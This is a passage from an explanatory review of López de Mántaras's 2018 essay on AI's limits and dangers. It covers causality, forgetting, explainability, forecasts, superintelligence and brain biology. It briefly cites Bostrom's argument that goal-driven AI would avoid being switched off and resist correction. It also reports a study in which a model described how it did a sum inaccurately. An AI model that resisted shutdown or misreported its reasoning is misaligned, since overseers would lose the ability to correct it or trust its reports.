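López de Mántaras writes that deep learning can learn "symmetrical mathematical functions" but not asymmetrical relations, and so cannot tell that the rising sun causes a rooster to crow rather than the reverse. The mathematical claim is wrong, since a network can easily learn that 7 is greater than 3 and that 3 is not greater than 7. Correlation, however, is symmetrical, and his source, *The Book of Why* (2018) by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, makes the sounder point that correlations alone don't show which thing causes the other.

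Suppose someone watches a farm for 100 quarter-hours around dawn and counts these cases:

| | Rooster crows | Rooster is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sun rises** | 40 | 10 |
| **Sun doesn't rise** | 10 | 40 |

If the sun causes the crowing, we can suppose that the sun rises in half of 100 periods, and that the rooster crows in 80% of those and 20% of the others. That predicts 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 periods with both. If the crowing causes the sunrise, we can suppose that the rooster crows in half the periods, and that the sun rises in 80% of those and 20% of the others. That also predicts 40. The two explanations predict the same counts for all four combinations of sunrise and crowing, so more watching won't decide between them.

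An experiment will. Make the rooster crow in 100 periods chosen at random, perhaps by playing it a recording of a rival. If crowing causes the sunrise, the sun should rise in about 80 of them. If it doesn't, the sun should rise in about 50, as before. Knowing which came first wouldn't have helped, because roosters start crowing before dawn. (In 2013, Tsuyoshi Shimmura and Takashi Yoshimura showed that an internal clock drives this early crowing, even in constant dim light.)

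The essay's claim that networks were "unable" to tell cause from effect was already too strong in 2018. For quantities such as altitude and temperature, the scatter in the data sometimes gives a clue about which one causes the other. In 2017, David Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a network to use such clues, and it correctly identified the cause in 79% of a standard set of real examples. Networks can also learn from experiments. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that agents trained only to imitate an expert's experiments could later run their own and use causal links that had never appeared in their training.

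In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published a theorem showing that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it makes nearly the best decisions across a wide enough range of changes to them. Roughly, one could reconstruct the model from the way the agent's choices shift as conditions change. The theorem doesn't show that any particular network is that adaptable.

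Evidence about causal reasoning in language models is mixed. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got 97% of the same standard examples right, but the examples named the quantities, many of which had probably appeared in its training data. Zhijing Jin and colleagues removed the names and described only how the quantities were correlated, and 17 models of the time did little better than guessing. In the more recent tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% on questions about causes and events over time, against 97.0% for people. Many of the models' mistakes in that study came from misreading the picture, so the gap may reflect problems with vision more than with causal reasoning.

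### Catastrophic forgetting

López de Mántaras writes that a network trained to play Go and then to tell cats from dogs will "completely forget" Go. He calls this "powerful proof" that such systems don't learn anything, at least in the human sense.

Training a single artificial neuron on a second task can make it fail at the first. Suppose the neuron has two inputs and outputs their weighted sum, with no threshold. Its first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and training sets both weights to 1. Its second task is to output 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, training on this task changes only the first weight, lowering it to 0. The neuron now outputs (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 1 on the first task instead of 2. Weights of 0 and 2 would solve both tasks, but training on the second task alone cannot produce them because it leaves the second weight at 1.

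López de Mántaras was right that a neural network trained in the ordinary way on a new task tends to forget old ones, but he mentions none of the remedies that researchers had studied. One is rehearsal, which mixes some old examples into the new training, and Anthony Robins had studied it by 1995. In 2016, Andrei Rusu and colleagues instead froze the old network and attached new parts for each new task. A year later, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimated which weights mattered most to old tasks and made those harder to change, which let one network learn several Atari games in turn.

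A network must learn Go before it can forget it, so forgetting doesn't prove that the network never learned. The brain may also risk overwriting old memories with new ones. In 1995, James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and replays them to the cortex, so that they don't overwrite what the cortex already holds. If they were right, brains and networks differ in how they protect old memories, but this doesn't show that only brains learn.

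Developers of language models largely avoid the problem by mixing many subjects in one long training run and freezing the weights before release. The model can use new information from the conversation or from saved notes, but that isn't the continuous learning "throughout their existence" that López de Mántaras wanted. Changing the weights later can still do great damage. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a language model. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell by 89% with ordinary training, but by only 11% when they updated just the memory units most specific to the new facts.

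### Explanations, data and energy

López de Mántaras calls neural networks "black boxes" and says any intelligent system must be able to explain itself. In *Mètode*, he gives good practical reasons for wanting explanations: they help people correct errors, find bias in the training data and check that a right answer wasn't a coincidence. He suggests training a simple, transparent system to imitate the network. LIME, a tool that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, already did something similar for single decisions.

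But people can be intelligent without explaining themselves well. In a 1977 article, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but gave reasons such as its quality.

Language models make similar mistakes. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Networks can now give explanations, but people can't simply trust them.

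López de Mántaras also wanted learning methods that need less data. Developers have instead used more. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion pieces of words in 2024, while a child hears something like 100 million words by the early teens. Once trained, though, a model can often learn a new task from a few examples.

López de Mántaras's warning that energy could become a main barrier looks even more accurate. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Slow grid connections are already one of the limits on growth.

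### The research forecasts

The hybrid systems that López de Mántaras put first have done well in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in 2024, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. It combined a language model that suggested extra lines for a diagram with a symbolic program that deduced what followed. But most of the progress in AI more broadly came from training larger networks on more data, which is closer to the forecast he made in *Mètode* and then dropped.

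López de Mántaras also thought machines particularly needed formal languages for representing knowledge, and algorithms that could use them to answer questions "on almost any subject". Machines now answer such questions without anyone having to write the knowledge down in a formal language first.

Cognitive architectures, which combine perception, memory, reasoning and action in one system, have partly come about. Developers turn language models into agents by adding memory, tools and a loop for choosing the next action, and in 2023 Theodore Sumers and colleagues compared these agents with older cognitive architectures. The parts still don't work together as López de Mántaras hoped. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) gives a list of problems close to his, naming embodiment, symbol grounding, causality and memory as problems to solve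 before language models reach human-level general intelligence.

López de Mántaras wanted researchers to explore neuromorphic hardware, chips modelled on neurons, as an energy-saving alternative, but it has not become one. In 2024 Intel built a research prototype with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, but the leading models run on more conventional chips.

López de Mántaras's best forecast was that AI would change the creative process in the arts. From 2022, programs such as Midjourney let anyone make pictures from a written description, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 included limits on AI among their demands. He expected the change to come from computational creativity, his own field, but it came mostly from general methods of learning from huge collections of human work.

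### Has AI advanced toward generality?

In 2018, López de Mántaras wrote that AI had "hardly advanced at all" toward general intelligence. The claim is no longer true, but it was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. Although the transformer already existed, no system had anything like a human range of abilities.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Success in mathematics alone would be no better evidence of generality than success at chess, but Claude models, unlike chess programs, also write software, play poker and answer questions about photographs. Their abilities are broad but uneven. The paper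 in which Kelly and colleagues mention the Riemann result also includes a question that several models failed, which asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the key findings and rated their own work above better work by people. These results show that the models fall short of skilled researchers, but not that they are narrow, since many capable people would also fail the test.

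López de Mántaras would probably see these failures as "competence without comprehension", Dennett's phrase for doing a task well without understanding it. But López de Mántaras uses the phrase to draw a sharper division than Dennett's view supports, since Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is itself made up of competences. On Dennett's view, a model that judges its own work badly may understand research less well than a good researcher does but still understand some of it.

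Driverless cars test the essay's claim that the hardest abilities are those needed in "unrestricted and not previously prepared surroundings". Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, and the company found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). City traffic is far less controlled than a chessboard, although Waymo maps its streets in detail beforehand. In November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

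## Which dangers does the essay put first, and how has it been received?

López de Mántaras ends the essay with the risks of AI. He writes that the "true dangers" are present ones, such as the loss of privacy, rather than a "highly improbable technological singularity" brought about by superintelligent machines. He explains why he thinks the singularity improbable much earlier, while discussing neural networks.

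### The case against the singularity

The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in 1993 for the moment when machines become more intelligent than people and the future stops being predictable. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would happen in 2045, and expected engineers to learn to build such machines largely by reverse-engineering the brain. López de Mántaras names neither of them in his BBVA OpenMind essay, where he defines the singularity as superintelligences "based on replicas of the brain" that will supposedly arrive within twenty-five years. Neural networks leave out glial cells and most of the complexity of real neurons, so they are far from being replicas. He concludes that such predictions have "little scientific merit".

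The English translation obscures this by saying that the brain's complexity "raises the idea of" the singularity, as if complexity supported the idea. In the Catalan speech, López de Mántaras plainly meant the opposite. He also gave different figures for how far away the singularity was predicted to be. The figure was thirty years in a BBVA interview, *Artificial intelligence is not around the corner* (2017), about twenty in the speech and in *Mètode*, and twenty-five in the essay, or about 2043. Each time he was reporting other people's forecasts, without saying whose.

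His earlier figure of 90% glia doesn't fit the cell count that Azevedo and colleagues published in 2009, which Lent (2025) defends in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, thinks the number of neurons is much less certain, somewhere between 61 and 99 billion. But even with 61 billion neurons, there would have to be about 550 billion glia to make up 90% of the brain's cells. That is more than six times the number of non-neuronal cells in the 2009 count.

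The essay's softer claim, that "most" brain cells are glia, is true of some parts of the brain. A 2009 count found about 61 billion other cells to 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex and the white matter beneath it, but only 16 billion other cells to 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum. A later count, *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, found 1.5 glia per neuron in one area of human cortex. Including other kinds of cell, there were 2.3 non-neurons per neuron, so glia outnumbered neurons but made up only about 45% of all cells in that area.

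The function of glia matters more to the argument than their number. In 2013 Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues transplanted human glial precursor cells into newborn mice, and as adults these mice learned faster than ordinary ones. A replica of the brain without glia might therefore lack something important.

López de Mántaras has been right about replicas so far. In the speech he also doubted the usefulness of the Human Brain Project, a European programme that began in 2013 and aimed to simulate the brain. It ended ten years later without a working simulation of a human brain. In 2024 researchers finished a wiring diagram, which is not yet a working copy, of an adult fruit fly's brain. That brain has about 139,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

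López de Mántaras's argument against superintelligence covers only superintelligence that comes from copying the brain. He accepts that programs already "far outstrip" people at chess and Go, and none of those programs has anything like glia. To rule out superintelligence altogether, he would have to show that other approaches, such as training ever larger networks, couldn't produce it either, and he doesn't try to. Yet by the end of the essay he calls superintelligence in general improbable, no longer just the kind that comes from copying the brain.

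### Forecasts for 2043

Doubts about a twenty-five-year deadline were common in 2018. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061. But they also gave a 10% chance that this would happen within nine years, which suggests that they took early dates more seriously than López de Mántaras did.

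The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on whether and when an AI system on the market will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting contests. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Without that assumption, their forecasts imply very roughly a 25% chance by 2043.

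So the typical expert thinks López de Mántaras is probably right about the date, but a one-in-four chance that he is wrong is much higher than "little scientific merit" suggests. The panel may also have been too cautious. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

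The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a different route to superintelligence in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on whether the improvements come faster and faster. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under two years. If each later doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the ten take about sixteen years.

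Some evidence on this came in November 2026 from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

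Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if this acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, more cautiously treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, AI's improvements to itself would have to speed up further improvements even without more computing power. Nobody has shown that they would. Still, someone who calls superintelligence "highly improbable" now has to argue against this possibility, and the number of glia in the brain has no bearing on it.

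### The dangers he thought were already here

| Danger | Example in the essay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Search engines and phone assistants that infer what we think and feel | A right to a copy of one's data and control over its use |
| Errors and ethical dilemmas in software | A car that runs over a pedestrian to protect its passengers | Regulation, and ethics training for engineers |
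| Unemployment | Companies that need fewer staff | Nothing specific |
| Autonomous weapons | Machines that decide whom to kill | A ban |

The warning about **privacy** had good evidence behind it. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell found that a program could judge people's personalities from their Facebook likes more accurately than their friends could. Much of the remedy was about to become law through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018 and gives people a right to a copy of their data and often a right to make companies delete it. The essay doesn't mention the regulation. López de Mántaras thought people should decide who may use their data, whereas the regulation lets companies process some of it without consent. Even giving people that choice might not protect privacy very well, because a company can learn from millions of willing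 users what people with certain habits tend to be like, then apply this to someone who has shared very little.

López de Mántaras's general point about errors, that complex software always contains mistakes, is more useful than his example of the car. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. The problem was the program's poor recognition of a person with a bicycle, not a dilemma about whom to save.

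He gives **unemployment** a single sentence, offers no estimate, and does not discuss retraining, taxes or benefits. Economists already disagreed widely about how many jobs were at risk. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, while a 2016 OECD study that looked at the tasks within each job estimated 9%.

López de Mántaras discusses **autonomous weapons** in the most detail. The laws of war require soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate force and take precautions that limit the damage. He thinks it will be "almost impossible" for machines to make these judgments. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't panic or seek revenge. López de Mántaras replies that even if machines became good enough, it would be "indecent"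 to let them decide to kill. This objection is moral, so better technology wouldn't remove it. But someone who cares most about civilian deaths might still prefer robots if they killed fewer civilians.

Countries have moved slowly towards his view. In December 2024, 166 of them voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, which is far short of a ban. The EU's AI Act, passed earlier that year, prohibits some uses of AI but exempts military ones, so it does not cover these weapons, his clearest case for prohibition.

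For the other dangers, the essay calls for regulation but says little about what the rules should be. López de Mántaras had been more specific the year before, in 2017, when he and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels launched the Barcelona Declaration. It asked, among other things, that people always be able to tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. The essay puts more weight on education, which he writes should begin at school so that citizens can control intelligent technologies "rather than being controlled by them".

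### Minds "alien to our values"

López de Mántaras argues that machines, with their different bodies and upbringing, will be "alien to our values and human needs", and that this should make us think about limits on AI. This argument fits oddly with his dismissal of superintelligence. Following Joseph Weizenbaum, he says that no machine should make fully autonomous decisions or give advice when doing so requires wisdom gained from human experience.

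Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes human judgement. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask this, and believed computers ought not to do a judge's work, whether or not they could.

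The rule is stricter than it looks because it covers advice. Taken literally, it forbids a chatbot from helping someone decide whether to leave a marriage. Many people now ask chatbots that sort of question, and some have nobody else to ask.

The idea of alien values is close to the worry behind many arguments about AI risk. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if we can't easily interrupt a machine, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. López de Mántaras agrees that intelligence doesn't bring human values with it, but he doesn't discuss machines that pursue goals of their own or resist correction. His remedy is for people to keep certain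 decisions for themselves, which works only if the machines leave those decisions to them.

This worry doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a general AI no cleverer than a person could do great harm if it ran as a million copies and acted without regard for human needs. López de Mántaras thinks general AI is distant but possible, so by his own account the problem could arise without a singularity.

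His explanation of why machines would have alien values is weaker. A tiger has a body and grows up in the same physical world as we do, yet it doesn't share our values. A chatbot can describe those values in detail without having a body. Describing values isn't the same as holding them, but it is hard to see how giving the chatbot a body would lead it to hold them.

A danger's improbability doesn't settle where it should rank, because even a 1% chance of a disaster that killed everyone would mean about 80 million expected deaths. Sceptics reply that such probabilities are guesses, and that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published some evidence against the claim about distraction in 2025. In their experiments with more than 10,000 people, participants who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present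 harms.

### Reception

The essay seems to have had little influence on research since the book's launch in Madrid. Searches for its English and Spanish titles find no scholarly work that uses it, though they could miss works that shorten the title or misspell López de Mántaras's name. They would also miss works that cite the *Mètode* article instead, which is easier to cite because it appeared in a journal.

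### What he has written since

López de Mántaras had long held some of these views. The 2017 blog post *strong artificial intelligence* quotes a 2013 talk in which he said that machine intelligence would still differ from ours in 100,000 or 200,000 years.

In his later writing for general readers, López de Mántaras keeps the essay's main claims but worries more about machines that don't understand what they are doing. In *El traje nuevo de la inteligencia artificial* ("The new suit of artificial intelligence"), López de Mántaras (2020) asked whether AI's latest boom had brought general AI close or whether AI was naked, like the emperor in the story. He complained that people were leaving more and more important decisions to supposedly intelligent machines that understood "absolutely nothing". This is Weizenbaum's rule with a different justification, since in 2018 he wanted to keep decisions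 from machines because their minds would be alien. The newer reason is easier to apply because it concerns programs that banks and courts could already buy.

López de Mántaras (2022), in *Intel·ligència artificial*, still described AI systems as very limited and specific, despite their "indisputable" successes. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he applied his earlier argument to the new models in the Barcelona City Council article *Myths and realities of artificial intelligence*. He wrote that they have "competence without understanding" because without bodies they cannot interact with the world and have nothing real to connect their words to.

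This changes the role of the body in his argument. In the essay, López de Mántaras argued that a machine needs a body to be generally intelligent. GPT-4 was already an awkward case for that claim because it could write programs, translate and answer law exam questions. In the article, he argues that a machine needs a body to understand, which is harder to disprove by pointing to what a chatbot can do. But he also counted "generating text" as a specific task, alongside recognising things in pictures. That is a very broad use of "specific", since a person can do most office work by generating text.

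López de Mántaras still distinguished specific from general AI in a 2024 set of slides, *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?* (López de Mántaras, 2024), which labels the first "current AI" and the second "the future AI?". One of his examples of specific AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is a good example because it does one thing extremely well, but it is also a much easier case for him than a chatbot. The same year he published a popular book, *100 cosas que hay que saber sobre inteligencia artificial* ("100 things to know about artificial intelligence"), with chapters on medical decisions and on fighting bacteria and viruses. In the talk that the Bankinter Innovation Foundation reported, he still argued that AI needs a body to acquire common sense.
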